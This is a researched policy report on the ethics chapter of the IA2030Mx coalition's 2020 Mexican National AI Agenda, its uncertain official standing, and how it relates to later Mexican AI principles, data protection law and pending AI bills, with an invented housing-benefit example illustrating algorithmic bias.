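# Ethics and Responsible AI in the IA2030Mx Coalition's National AI Agenda for Mexico

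## The IA2030Mx coalition and the status of its Agenda

The Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial (Mexican National Artificial Intelligence Agenda, "the Agenda") is a set of proposals for how Mexico should develop and use artificial intelligence. IA2030Mx, a coalition of companies, universities, civil-society groups and public bodies, published it in September 2020. Ethics is one of its six themes. The coalition formed in 2018 around an AI strategy that the federal government had just launched, but by the time it published the Agenda, a different government with other priorities was in office. The Agenda's standing has been unclear ever since. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation to which Mexico belongs, lists it as a national AI strategy but could not confirm with the Mexican government whether it was official policy.

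### How the coalition formed

In 2017 the federal government and partners from business, universities, civil society and international cooperation decided to write what would be the first national AI strategy in Latin America. Gomez-Mont and Zapata, who led the work, describe it in *Mexico* (2020), a policy brief for the Latin American development bank CAF. Constanza Gomez-Mont runs C Minds, which later co-founded the coalition, and Enrique Zapata took part from the government side. Zapata and Gomez-Mont add detail in an article for Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. Much of what is known about the coalition's early years comes from these two, who had good reason to present it as a success.

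The first step was a study, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution* (2018), which C Minds wrote with the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the Mexican and British governments commissioned it and that it drew on more than 80 experts. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, who compare six countries' strategies in *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2021), say the British Embassy commissioned it and report more than 60 interviews.

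The study's recommendations covered five areas: governance and public services, research and development, skills and education, data infrastructure, and ethics and regulation. Under ethics and regulation, it recommended guidelines and codes of practice for AI. In its summary of the study, the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Mexico AI Strategy* also lists a Mexican AI ethics council that would issue guidelines and set quality marks, and a reform of competition law to reflect the value of data. Under data infrastructure, the study recommended that INAI, then the national data protection authority, review the privacy rules. These recommendations predate the Agenda by two years and are not evidence of what the coalition later recommended.

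In March 2018 the Office of the President launched the strategy itself, known as IA-MX 2018. As Zapata and Gomez-Mont set it out, it consisted of five actions:

1. Develop an inclusive governance framework, through an AI sub-commission that the Office of the President would lead and in which industry, civil society, academia and some local governments would sit.
2. Identify the uses and needs of AI in industry, along with good practice inside government.
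3. Open the study's medium- and long-term recommendations to public consultation.
4. Support Mexico's leadership on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20.
5. Promote continuity from one administration to the next, by working with all interested parties towards an official national AI policy.

Even the government's own strategy, in its fifth action, described an official national policy as something still to be written. The text of IA-MX 2018 is hard to check because, according to OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, a chapter of a 2022 study by the OECD and CAF, the strategy was not publicly available and the reviewers had to rely on the accounts of people involved. Federal bodies, not the coalition, also issued a set of AI principles and an impact questionnaire in 2018, as OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* records.

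IA2030Mx grew out of this effort in 2018. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that its purpose was to coordinate the work of different sectors, present a common position on AI and keep the subject under discussion. According to the OECD and CAF chapter, the founders also wanted to carry out the vision in the government's strategy.

Sources disagree about who founded the coalition. The *Mexican National AI Agenda* entry in the OECD's online policy database counts nine founding institutions "from all sectors" and calls the result a citizen coalition. Zapata and Gomez-Mont count ten, with growth to more than 110 participants, and say that the government launched the coalition in partnership with the others. Neither source names the founders, so it is unclear whether the tenth was a government office or one of the counts is wrong. The disagreement over the government's role matters more, because an agenda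 with official origins has a much stronger claim to speak for the state than one from a citizens' group. Both descriptions could be fair, since public bodies took part from the start and the federal government's interest then declined.

### From consultation to Agenda

Andrés Manuel López Obrador succeeded Enrique Peña Nieto as president in December 2018. Officials who had worked on the strategy told the OECD and CAF that much of the country's digital government work then stopped because priorities had shifted. In 2021, García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez found that López Obrador had not yet followed up on a national AI strategy. The continuity promised in IA-MX 2018 therefore depended on people outside the federal government.

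One of the coalition's first actions was to run a national public consultation on AI, which looks like the one IA-MX 2018 had called for. Neither the OECD and CAF nor Zapata and Gomez-Mont say how many people answered or how the coalition reached them. Without knowing the number and make-up of the respondents, nobody can judge how far the consultation represented Mexican opinion. It was probably a questionnaire, because an undated set of lecture slides, *Legislación de IA*, places an "Encuesta Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial" (national AI survey) directly after the coalition in a list of Mexican milestones.

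The findings prompted the coalition to draft something more comprehensive. From late 2019 it worked through six groups, one per theme, and C Minds chaired the exercise. Zapata and Gomez-Mont do not name whoever led the group on AI ethics. The Agenda of September 2020 kept the same six themes:

- data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity;
- ethics;
- research and development;
- governance, government and public services;
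- skills, capacities and education;
- Mexicans abroad.

Five of the six themes clearly come from the 2018 study. The coalition added a theme on Mexicans abroad, attached cybersecurity to data, and shortened "ethics and regulation" to "ethics". *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones*, from the advisory council of the telecommunications regulator (IFT), lists only five themes and groups ethics with governance, government and public services. The OECD's list and the coalition's own working groups both keep ethics separate, so six is the safer count.

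García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, who read and cite the Agenda, summarise its purpose as researching, developing and using AI to narrow inequality and reduce social and environmental problems. The OECD's database entry adds the competitiveness of companies to those aims.

### Recommendation, policy or law

Recommendations, government policies and binding laws are easy to confuse. A recommendation is advice that anyone can write and that the people it addresses may ignore. A government policy is a course of action that a public authority adopts, usually with an office in charge and some funding. It directs the work of officials, but a later government can let it lapse, as seems to have happened to IA-MX 2018. A binding law passes through the legislature, creates duties that courts and authorities can enforce, and stays in force until it is repealed or struck down.

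On 29 January 2026, two federal bodies, the science ministry Secihti and the digital agency ATDT, presented a declaration of ethics and good practice for AI. In Secihti's announcement, *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026), the head of the ministry called the declaration a roadmap for public policy decisions. It is an official text, which the Agenda is not known to be, but it is not a statute. The following month, Senator Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz (2026) introduced a bill for a national AI law, which would create binding rules only if Congress passed it.

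The Agenda began as a recommendation, and whether it ever became policy is disputed. The OECD and CAF wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether the government had adopted the Agenda, and that they had asked the Government of Mexico but could not get an answer. They also noted that the Agenda was part of the portfolio of Mexican efforts submitted to the OECD's AI policy observatory, which is the strongest evidence of some official recognition. But listing a document among national initiatives falls well short of adopting it, and the OECD and CAF considered the question open even though they knew about the submission.

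The OECD observatory's database classes the Agenda as a national AI strategy, gives its status as "Active", and names the Secretariat of Economy alongside IA2030Mx as the organisation responsible for developing it. The rest of the entry makes it hard to conclude from these details that Mexico has a national strategy in force.

The entry's five stated objectives are the five actions of IA-MX 2018 in almost the same words. One of them is to open the medium- and long-term recommendations of "the Policy Report" to public consultation, which makes sense for a strategy from March 2018 but little sense for the Agenda, which the coalition wrote after its consultation and partly because of it. The entry also gives 2018 as the start year. Yet it lists the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), a separate alliance that did not exist until 2023, "and other actors" as responsible for implementation.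 The entry therefore seems to combine material from at least three moments under one title.

The practical details also suggest that the Agenda is not a government programme. No government department is listed as the implementer. The coalition's board writes the progress reports, and the results of the evaluation are not public. The estimated budget is €120,000 a year, which would be very little for carrying out a national strategy across six fields and is closer to the running costs of a small organisation.

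Other observers have not treated the Agenda as a policy in force. The telecommunications regulator's advisory council, which knew of the Agenda, judged in 2021 that the efforts of academic and business organisations were insufficient without continuous, coordinated government action. UNESCO's 2024 assessment of Mexico's readiness for ethical AI, hosted by ONU México, makes recommendations for a national AI strategy, which suggests that none was active. Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes*, still find no comprehensive national strategy. The coalition has outlasted its official backing, and the International Science Council (2025) describes it as an ongoing initiative.

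The Agenda is best read as a coalition's recommendations, with some recognition from government but no confirmed adoption. It is not law. Even if its adoption were confirmed, it would be wrong to say that "Mexico requires" something because the Agenda proposes it.

### Documents with similar names

Part of the trouble is that the titles are similar. The title of ANIA's document, Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030, shares most of its words with the title of the coalition's Agenda, and it includes 2030, as does the coalition's name. Robles Belmont and Sued (2026), in *Imaginarios de la Inteligencia Artificial en México*, call ANIA's text "prenormative", meaning that it precedes regulation and advises the incoming administration. The OECD lists it on a separate database page, *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México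 2024-2030*.

| Document | Issued by | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico* | Oxford Insights and C Minds | 2018 | Commissioned advice to the government |
| IA-MX 2018 | Office of the President | March 2018 | Government strategy, apparently lapsed |
| The Agenda | IA2030Mx | September 2020 | Coalition's recommendations, no confirmed adoption |
| *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional*, 2024-2030 | ANIA | 2024 | Alliance's recommendations to the next government |

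Slides on the science ministry's website list the "Agenda Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA)" under 2020. They have the same title as a talk by Hiram Ponce Espinosa, vice-president of the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence, that Secihti (2025) scheduled for 11 June 2025 at a forum on AI and supercomputing. The abbreviation fits those words, but ANIA is also the name of the 2023 alliance, so someone who searches for "ANIA" to find the 2020 ethics chapter will find a different document by different people.

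The Australian National University's catalogue record, *Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial*, also gets the author and date wrong. It lists the OECD as author and 2018 as the year, and cites the OECD's website as its source. The reference list in the OECD and CAF study correctly gives the author as Coalición IA2030Mx and the year as 2020.

Scholars sometimes merge the documents on purpose. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez put the 2018 study and the Agenda into a single table, explaining that they wanted one picture of the strategy Mexico was planning. That is defensible in a comparison between countries, but the table alone is not enough to attribute the principles it lists, among them transparency and responsibility, to the Agenda. Their running text is more useful because they cite the documents separately there, with the 2018 study cited for the ethics council and the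 coalition for a passage on human rights.

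## Human rights, transparency, accountability and inclusion in the ethics chapter

Ethics is the second of the Agenda's six themes. According to the OECD's database entry, one of the Agenda's aims is to lay the foundations for the ethical development and use of AI while limiting present and future social and environmental risks. This account of the ethics chapter relies on published descriptions of the Agenda, not its text. Neither the OECD's entry nor the study by García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez gives the chapter's structure, its diagnosis of Mexico's situation or its full list of recommendations.

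### What the coalition recommended

García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez attribute three positions on ethics and rights to the Agenda. The coalition wanted an analysis of four rights (freedom of expression, privacy, equality and non-discrimination) so that AI would improve people's lives. It wanted constant review of the human-rights approach to keep up with advances in AI. It also considered a national AI strategy decisive for the country's development, with human rights and ethics at the strategy's core. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez cite the Agenda as a whole, so these positions may come from the ethics chapter or from another part.

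They name no body to carry out these recommendations and set no deadline. Their summary table sorts Mexico's goals into short, medium and long term, and one short-term goal bears on ethics: a review of data protection law that would widen access to data under ethical criteria and protect privacy. That short-term deadline may not be the coalition's, because the table merges the Agenda with the 2018 study, which had already recommended a review of the privacy rules. The table's wording is also closer to the 2018 study. It has a theme called "ethics and regulations", similar to the 2018 heading, and leaves out Mexicans abroad, the theme that the coalition added.

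There is better evidence that the Agenda assigned few tasks to anyone. Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos*, describe the Agenda as a valuable exercise in consultation and in setting general criteria. But they list obstacles to its adoption, including the lack of a widely participatory action plan that named the responsible institutions, sought public money and provided for monitoring. So the ethics recommendations were probably general criteria too, with no ministry in charge of them. The coalition did set measurable objectives, but according to the OECD's entry, the board chose them based on what the group itself could achieve, so they committed the coalition and no one in government.

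### Mexico in the 2021 comparison

The six countries that García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez compared were Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay. They divided each strategy into four parts and looked in each part for ethics and for human rights, going by the wording or by their own interpretation of it. For Mexico they examined the Agenda and the 2018 study together, with this result:

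| Part of the strategy | Ethics | Human rights |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | No | Yes |
| Principles | No | Yes |
| Themes and actions | Yes | No |
| Vision and goals | Yes | No |

On this reading, Mexico's planners made human rights an aim and a principle but gave them no programme of work, while ethics had a programme of work but was not stated as an aim or a principle. Of the six countries, only Argentina and Brazil made human rights a theme for action. Brazil's strategy included human rights impact reports, which would give officials a specific document to produce.

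The pattern is less informative about the Agenda than it looks because the two columns largely describe different documents. The two scholars took most of their ethics material from the 2018 study and most of their human rights material from the Agenda. Mexico was also the only country where they found no ethics among the objectives, although the OECD lists ethical AI development among the Agenda's aims. This may be because they condensed two documents into a single objective. They acknowledge that other researchers could draw the categories differently.

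They found that strategies across the region mention ethics more often than human rights. But their own citations suggest that human rights were at least as prominent as ethics in the Agenda itself.

### Four principles and their neighbours

The merged table lists four principles for Mexico: human rights, equity and social welfare, transparency, and "responsabilidad y obligaciones" (responsibility and obligations). The separate citation described above links human rights to the Agenda. The OECD's entry gives some support for inclusion, since it mentions inclusive development and narrower gaps in equality. Only the table links transparency and accountability to the Agenda. It does not define its labels, so this section uses their ordinary meanings rather than the coalition's.

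**Human rights** are claims that people already hold, especially against the state. To respect them, an agency would have to identify which rights a system affects before using it, change or abandon the system if it infringes them, and check again whenever the system changes. A developer would have to limit the personal data the system uses and test whether it treats groups of people unequally. Inclusion is the principle closest to human rights, because equality is itself a right. But rights set a minimum for how the state may treat anyone, while inclusion also concerns who benefits from a system and who has a say in it, even when nobody's rights are at risk.

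**Transparency** means disclosing that an agency uses a system, along with the system's purpose, data and supplier. Explainability means that a person affected by a particular result can learn, in terms they understand, why the system produced it. An agency could publish all its code without helping an applicant understand a result. The two often appear together. In García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez's summary of the OECD's 2019 principle, disclosure should let people understand and challenge results. A 2024 list of principles from the think tank Centro México Digital, reproduced by Ricaurte and colleagues, also puts transparency and explainability under one heading, along with auditability. The word "transparency" in a Mexican policy document could therefore mean disclosure, explainability or both.

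**Accountability** requires more than disclosure and explanation. Somebody must answer for the outcome, submit to review and put right what went wrong. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez ask who is responsible for a decision made with AI, what penalty applies and how the injured party obtains redress. The usual Spanish term is "rendición de cuentas", which does not appear in the table's label. "Responsabilidad" is broader, because an official can be responsible for a system without having to account to anyone for it. Accountability is especially hard to establish when the supplier is abroad, and Ricaurte and colleagues note that the systems used in Mexico's public sector are often foreign. They want the rules to make the people and organisations that deploy a system responsible for it.

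**Inclusion** has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Inclusion in benefits means that a system serves people whom services usually miss, such as those without internet access. Inclusion in design means that these people help decide what the system is for and how it works. A ministry can achieve the first through careful planning without consulting anyone, and even wide consultation does not guarantee that the intended users can reach the system.

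### An invented case: ranking applicants for a benefit

Suppose a ministry can pay a housing benefit to 10,000 households and receives 40,000 applications. A program scores the applications, and the ministry pays the households with the highest scores. At first the ministry complies with all four principles. It publishes how the program works and explains its decision to every applicant. A named official is responsible for the ranking and can correct it. The scoring respects the four rights on the Agenda's list, everyone eligible can apply, and representatives of likely applicants helped design the program.

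The ministry then adds a rule that lowers the score of anyone who has protested against the government. It publishes the rule and explains it to those affected, and the official corrects cases of mistaken identity. The applicants' representatives took part in the decision but were outvoted. The process is still transparent, accountable and inclusive, but the rule violates freedom of expression.

Suppose the ministry drops the rule about protests but conceals the program. Its rejection letters read as if a caseworker had made the decision, and the representatives who helped design the program have signed confidentiality agreements. The scores are fair and the official still reopens wrong decisions, so the ministry breaches only transparency. If it announced the program and published its criteria, but could not tell a particular family why it ranked 12,000th, it would be transparent but would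 fail on explainability.

Accountability can fail even when a system is transparent. Suppose a family proves that somebody entered its income wrongly, and the ministry has disclosed everything and can show exactly how the error lowered the score. If nobody has a duty to act, the ministry refers the family to the software supplier, the supplier refers the family back, and the result stands.

The clearest example of a breach of inclusion alone is in design. Suppose officials decide what counts as housing need without asking anyone who might apply, but they are open about this, they answer for the results, and the money reaches every group fairly. A breach of inclusion in benefits is harder to separate from other breaches. If the ministry accepted applications only through an app in Spanish, many speakers of indigenous languages would miss out, and they could reasonably complain of discrimination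 as well.

Principles can also conflict when everyone acts in good faith. If the ministry published the full ranking, with names and scores, anybody could check it for favouritism, but they could also see which of their neighbours were poor, ill or in debt. A sensible compromise would be to publish the scoring rules and overall figures, give each family its own reasons and let an independent auditor see the rest. This would protect privacy but make the process somewhat less transparent, because applicants would have to trust the auditor. A list of principles with no order of priority does not settle how much of one to give up for the other.

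### Whether the principles bind anyone

None of these families could win a case by citing the Agenda. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez report the usual complaint from ethics researchers and human rights practitioners that ethical principles for AI are vague, have no institutions behind them, and in most cases are not binding. Ricaurte and colleagues likewise reject the assumption that ethical frameworks or self-regulation are enough to make AI serve the common good.

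The complaint is weaker for human rights than for the other principles. Ricaurte and colleagues put human rights treaties first among the international references for AI policy because treaties bind governments. A family penalised for protesting would have a legal argument even if the coalition had written nothing. Ricaurte and colleagues also hold that conventions and Mexican law oblige the government to let the most affected groups take part in making law and policy, which would give inclusion in design some legal backing too.

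Defenders of non-binding principles reply that these principles help governments create rules and institutions later. Legislators need agreed terms before they can draft duties, and an agency needs some idea of what it is supposed to check. The OECD takes a similar approach for Latin America and the Caribbean in *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022). It treats an ethical framework as one part of a larger arrangement, recommending that governments develop a national framework and provide lasting leadership to guide and oversee the adoption of AI.

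Mexico's record only partly supports this reply. In May 2019 the federal communications ministry published the conclusions of a discussion on AI in telecommunications and broadcasting, which had ethics as one of its three subjects. Ricaurte and colleagues recount that the participants proposed certification against ethical principles and ways to compensate people for harm. The undersecretariat in charge ceased to exist in August 2020, and nobody turned the conclusions into policy, even though a federal ministry had published them.

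More recent events look better for the defenders. Secihti and ATDT's *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026) are an official text, and Ruiz Ruiz's bill for a national AI law followed less than two weeks later. But the order of events does not show that the coalition's work led to either. The bill cites a July 2025 newspaper article whose title states that Mexico needs a national AI strategy, which the coalition had been urging in 2020.

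### The case for a participatory policy

Ricaurte and colleagues call for a "sovereign" AI policy, a more demanding proposal than better principles. By "sovereign" they mean that the policy should start from the interests of Mexican society, without foreign interference. They argue that it should come out of a participatory process and include a national strategy, an action plan with budgets and indicators, and regulation that protects human rights. The nine authors are Mexican specialists. The government had nominated some of them to the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, and others belong to a feminist AI research network.

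The 2024 paper criticises the Agenda because the only government support it acknowledged was from the head of a unit in the Secretariat of Economy, along with contributions from the foreign ministry. That support may be why the OECD's database names the Secretariat as a co-developer. The paper adds that no public body took responsibility for carrying out the Agenda from the start, and that few human rights specialists or organisations representing people whom AI might harm took part. It also says that British Embassy funding led some to question the legitimacy of a national strategy paid for from abroad. However, García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez mention the embassy in connection with the 2018 study but not the Agenda. The embassy may have funded both, or the 2024 paper may have applied a point about the study to the Agenda.

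The deepest disagreement is about who should take part. The coalition brought together different sectors and, according to *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence* (Flores, 2025), wanted to make knowledge of AI accessible to everyone, which is a form of inclusion in benefits. Ricaurte and colleagues want inclusion in design. They would include indigenous peoples, people with disabilities, migrants, platform workers and others whom earlier initiatives left out, in every discussion and not only in separate sessions on topics thought to concern them. They would also let industry take part without dominating. They make much the same criticism of ANIA, whose working groups drew many participants but did not represent the people most at risk of discrimination.

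Ricaurte and colleagues want public bodies to decide on AI through open, participatory procedures, particularly where it affects access to social programmes. In the invented case, the ministry would ask likely applicants whether to rank households by algorithm at all before asking them how. Ricaurte and colleagues also want public bodies to disclose how they award AI contracts, and they call for an analysis of effects on rights before, during and after a system's use, and proportionate redress for harm.

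These demands address the complaint about missing institutions more directly than anything attributed to the coalition in descriptions of the Agenda. But they are still advice, and they come from experts, not from the excluded groups. Even if those groups took part, hard choices would remain. Pensioners and young families might both help design the housing benefit but disagree about whose need should count for more, and the ministry would still have to choose and answer for its choice.

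## Algorithmic bias, data protection and AI in government

Little is known about what the Agenda recommends on bias, personal data and government use of AI. The coalition wanted an analysis of rights that included non-discrimination and privacy, which relate to bias and personal data. Mexico's short-term goals include a review of data protection law, but this may come from the 2018 study rather than the Agenda. The OECD's database entry lists one theme on data and another on governance and public services, but reports no recommendations under either.

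Published descriptions of the Agenda mention no specific remedy for biased systems under any of its six themes. The Australian National University's catalogue files the document under "Bias and Discrimination in AI", which suggests that the Agenda discusses bias. This is weak evidence because the catalogue record has errors elsewhere, and the heading does not show that the Agenda recommends a remedy.

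### How unequal results arise

Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a system's outputs that disadvantages some groups of people. In 2021 the advisory council of the telecommunications regulator, IFT, warned of prejudices that programmers build in without noticing. But bias can also occur when nobody involved is prejudiced and the code has no faults, if the data leave people out or the system is designed to predict the wrong thing.

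A hypothetical ministry ranks 40,000 applicants for 10,000 housing benefits. It trains its program on 10,000 households that inspectors have already visited, nine in ten of them in cities, and the program's only data on each household is its rent. Many rural families pay no rent because they built their own homes, often without drains or a solid floor.

| Households inspected | Number | In serious need | Share in need |
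|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, high rent | 4,500 | 3,150 | 70% |
| Urban, low rent | 4,500 | 900 | 20% |
| Rural, little or no rent | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The program cannot distinguish rural families from urban families with low rent, so it treats them as one group. Of the 5,500 households in that group, 1,800 are in serious need, so the program assigns every household in the group a 33% chance of serious need. This puts rural families joint last in the ranking, when they should come first. If the applicants have the same mix as the inspected households, 18,000 of them are urban families with high rents, and the money runs out before any rural family receives it.

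More representative data would only partly correct the pooled estimate. With 2,500 rural households in the sample instead of 1,000, and the rest split evenly between high and low rents, the estimate rises to 48%, still well below 70%. The ministry also has to record something that separates the two groups, such as location or, preferably, the condition of the house. Once it does, a sample of 1,000 rural households would let the program estimate their need to within about two percentage points, but with only 20, chance alone could easily move the estimate by ten points.

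A poorly chosen target is harder to spot. Measuring need requires an expensive visit. Suppose the ministry instead has the program predict how much housing aid each household received over the past five years, assuming that needier families received more. Two families live in equally bad housing. One lives near a ministry office and has had three grants, while the other lives four hours away and has had none. The program learns that distance lowers the expected amount of aid and ranks the distant family lower. Its predictions may be very accurate, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. The family near the office then receives the new benefit, which enters the records as a fourth grant and widens the gap when the ministry next trains the program.

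UNESCO's 2024 assessment of Mexico, hosted by ONU México, includes a diagram of this kind of cycle, in which structural biases carry over into AI systems. Another diagram shows the points in a dataset's life where developers can correct these biases. The rent example can be corrected through data collection, but the grants example requires the ministry, rather than a programmer, to decide what it means by need. To detect either problem, the ministry could inspect a random sample of applicants and check whether equally needy families in different groups are equally likely to be paid.

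The coalition wanted an analysis of non-discrimination, which could lead to any of these checks or to none. Some other governments in the region were more specific. According to the OECD's 2022 review, Peru's draft strategy would have required a socio-economic impact study of private-sector algorithms that classify people for benefits, opportunities or sanctions. Brazil's strategy included impact analyses of AI uses that directly affect the public. In Mexico, the IFT council suggested considering whether to legally require companies to keep records explaining their algorithms and to answer to the authorities for the results. The council was concerned about competition, including algorithms that collude or discriminate unduly, but the same records would help an investigator look for bias.

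### Personal data before and after 2025

Testing for bias often requires data that privacy law protects. To find out whether a system disadvantages applicants who speak indigenous languages, the ministry has to know who they are, and Mexican law treats ethnic origin as sensitive data. Privacy and equality, two of the rights on the Agenda's list, conflict here. A useful review of the law would have to settle when an agency may collect sensitive data to test a system, who may see the data and when the agency must delete it.

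When the coalition published the Agenda, a 2010 federal law covered personal data held by companies and other private parties, and a 2017 general law covered data held by public bodies. INAI, an authority that the constitution made independent of the government, enforced both laws at the federal level. It also oversaw transparency, hearing appeals from people whose requests for information federal agencies had refused.

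The 2017 law already covered part of the housing case. People could object to automated processing that assessed, without human intervention, matters such as their economic situation or behaviour, if it had unwanted legal effects or significantly affected their interests. Public bodies planning intensive processing of personal data also had to assess its impact and send the assessment to INAI, which could respond with non-binding recommendations. The right to object was weak because, if an official signed off every ranking without examining it properly, the ministry could argue that a human had intervened.

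The rules for companies were weaker. Regulations under the 2010 law required a company to tell people when it made a decision about them without human evaluation, but gave them no equivalent right to object. The coalition could reasonably have wanted to close this gap, although no published description of the Agenda specifies which provisions it wanted to change.

A constitutional amendment of December 2024 then abolished INAI. In March 2025 Congress replaced both data protection laws and the general transparency law, and gave most of INAI's federal data protection powers to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance. A body inside that ministry, Transparencia para el Pueblo (Transparency for the People), took over appeals about information held by the federal executive. The new private-sector law added a right to object to certain automated decisions, similar to one that already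 applied to public bodies.

People gained a right against companies, at least on paper, but lost an independent body they could appeal to in disputes with the government. If the housing ministry refuses to release its scoring rules, the applicant now appeals to a body within the same executive branch. The government said abolishing the independent body would end duplication and save money. Applicants can still go to court, but that is slow and expensive for someone who has just been refused a housing benefit.

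*Hacia una transparencia algorítmica*, a study by the free-expression organisation Article 19 of how governments disclose their use of algorithms, appeared in February 2025, after the amendment but before the new laws. Its chapter on Mexico covers the constitution, secondary legislation and the rules for buying emerging technologies. Congress rewrote some of that legislation within weeks, so the study is now more useful as a record of the earlier system. The material on purchasing is still relevant, because a ministry that buys a program without securing access to its workings may be unable to explain the program's results, even if the transparency law requires it to.

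### The Impact Analysis Guide

Data protection law deals with personal information, but a government system can do harm in other ways. Before the coalition wrote the Agenda, the federal government already had a tool for this, the Impact Analysis Guide, a questionnaire for agencies planning to use AI. The government published it in 2018 alongside the federal principles. The OECD describes the guide as a risk assessment tool and reports that the government based both documents on Canadian frameworks. Loyola (2023), in the preamble to an AI bill, records that the federal commission on electronic government approved an AI sub-commission on 30 April of the same year.

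The questionnaire covers five dimensions:

- the use and management of data;
- the process that the system supports;
- the system's autonomy and functions;
- its effects on individuals, companies and society;
- its effects on government operations.

The answers are worth points, and multipliers raise the score for systems with wider effects. The total places the system at one of four impact levels, and the duties increase with the level. At level IV, the highest, the duties apply before, during and after deployment.

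The Canadian model, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, illustrates such duties. Under Canada's directive on automated decision-making, before a department launches a level IV system, it must test the system's data for unintended bias and have experts review the system. Once the system is running, a human must make the final decision, and the department must give those affected a meaningful explanation, tell them how to challenge the decision, and monitor results. The directive took effect in 2019, so the Mexican officials were working from an earlier version, and their list may not match this one.

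The housing program shows how the scoring works. All the numbers used here are assumptions and do not come from the Guide. The ratings below run from 0 to 4, a single multiplier is set at 1 for a local pilot and 2 for a national program, and the cut-offs between levels are 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum.

| | Local pilot, official can correct | National, official can correct | National, automatic, adds health records |
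|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Process | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Effects on people | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Effects on government | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score out of 40 | 14 (35%) | 28 (70%) | 32 (80%) |
| Level | II | III | IV |

On these assumptions, the ministry could pilot the program at level II but would face stricter duties if it took the program nationwide. If it then removed the official and added health records, the program would reach level IV, and the ministry would have to meet that level's duties before launch and while the program ran. Under rules like Canada's, it would also have to put a human back in charge of the final decision.

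Grading lets a ministry reserve its scarce experts for the systems most likely to do harm. But a serious problem may not change the total. For example, penalising applicants who had protested against the government would leave every rating above unchanged. The agency also grades itself and has a reason to choose low ratings.

R3D (2025), a report by a Mexican digital rights organisation on predictive systems in public services, contrasts risk-based approaches with a framework of human rights obligations. It traces those obligations from a measure's conception through design, deployment and supervised use to suspension. Starting at conception matters because officials can still drop the idea easily then. The two approaches can work together. A ministry could first rule out anything that violates a right, then use a risk questionnaire to decide how closely to supervise the rest.

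No evidence has emerged that federal agencies used the Guide. It appeared at a bad time, in the year that the presidency changed hands and digital government work stalled. There is also no evidence that the Agenda builds on it. People who had worked on the government's strategy helped launch the coalition and very probably knew of the Guide, but that does not show that the Agenda recommended it.

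### The Chapultepec Principles and pending laws

More than seven years after that change of government, federal bodies returned to the subject with the Chapultepec Principles of January 2026. The principles start from the premise that technological advances are never socially neutral. According to Secihti and ATDT, the first principle deals with bias and calls for continuing review of data. Under the fifth and sixth, government use of AI should create public value, and public bodies should assess its effects before a system is used and while it is running. The tenth covers data quality and representativeness, privacy and security.

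Officials who apply the first and tenth principles to the housing program should notice that the data includes few rural families. They might not notice a bad target, because records of past grants can be complete, representative and up to date. An assessment of effects is more likely to find that problem, provided that the ministry compares payments with an independent measure of need rather than with its own scores.

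The principles are not binding. Secihti and ATDT describe them as guidance, so ignoring them would not itself be illegal, though a ministry that skipped the assessment might violate data protection law or constitutional rights. According to Secihti's announcement, its head, Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez, said at the launch that AI in government should extend rights, reduce inequality and improve access to essential services, aims close to the coalition's. The two bodies launched the declaration at a forum meant to open a national dialogue on AI, so they presented it as an early step.

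The declaration partly meets some of the coalition's known requests. It addresses equality and privacy, and its continuing data reviews are in the spirit of the coalition's call to keep the human-rights approach up to date, although they are narrower in scope. It is not the national strategy that the coalition considered decisive. *Del gobierno electrónico a la Inteligencia Artificial en México* (Arguelles Toache, 2026) examines the recent federal initiatives as steps in building a governance framework for public-sector AI, which is probably the fairest way to describe the declaration.

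Mexico has no dedicated AI law in force, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Mexico*, and none of the recent bills is known to have passed. In April 2025, the gazette of the Cámara de Diputados (2025) published a federal bill on ethical, sovereign and inclusive AI. That December, Guerra Mena (2025) submitted *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial*, a bill covering the public and private sectors, to the Senate. In January 2026, Mexico Business News reported a proposal to regulate AI through the data protection law instead, and Ruiz Ruiz's bill for a national AI law followed in February.

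## Comparison with the OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation

Mexico has endorsed both the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation. OECD members adopted the Principles in May 2019, before the coalition published the Agenda in September 2020, so the coalition could have drawn on them. UNESCO's member states did not adopt the Recommendation until November 2021, so any overlap with it means only that the coalition had similar ideas earlier.

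The coalition might, however, have seen a draft of UNESCO's Recommendation. According to UNESCO's *Primera versión del proyecto de recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia* (2020), a group of experts wrote the first version between late March and early May 2020 and planned to keep revising it until early September. The coalition's working groups had started in late 2019. The draft reached Mexican policy circles, since the advisory council of the telecommunications regulator, IFT, annexed it to its own advice on AI. But there is no evidence that the coalition used it.

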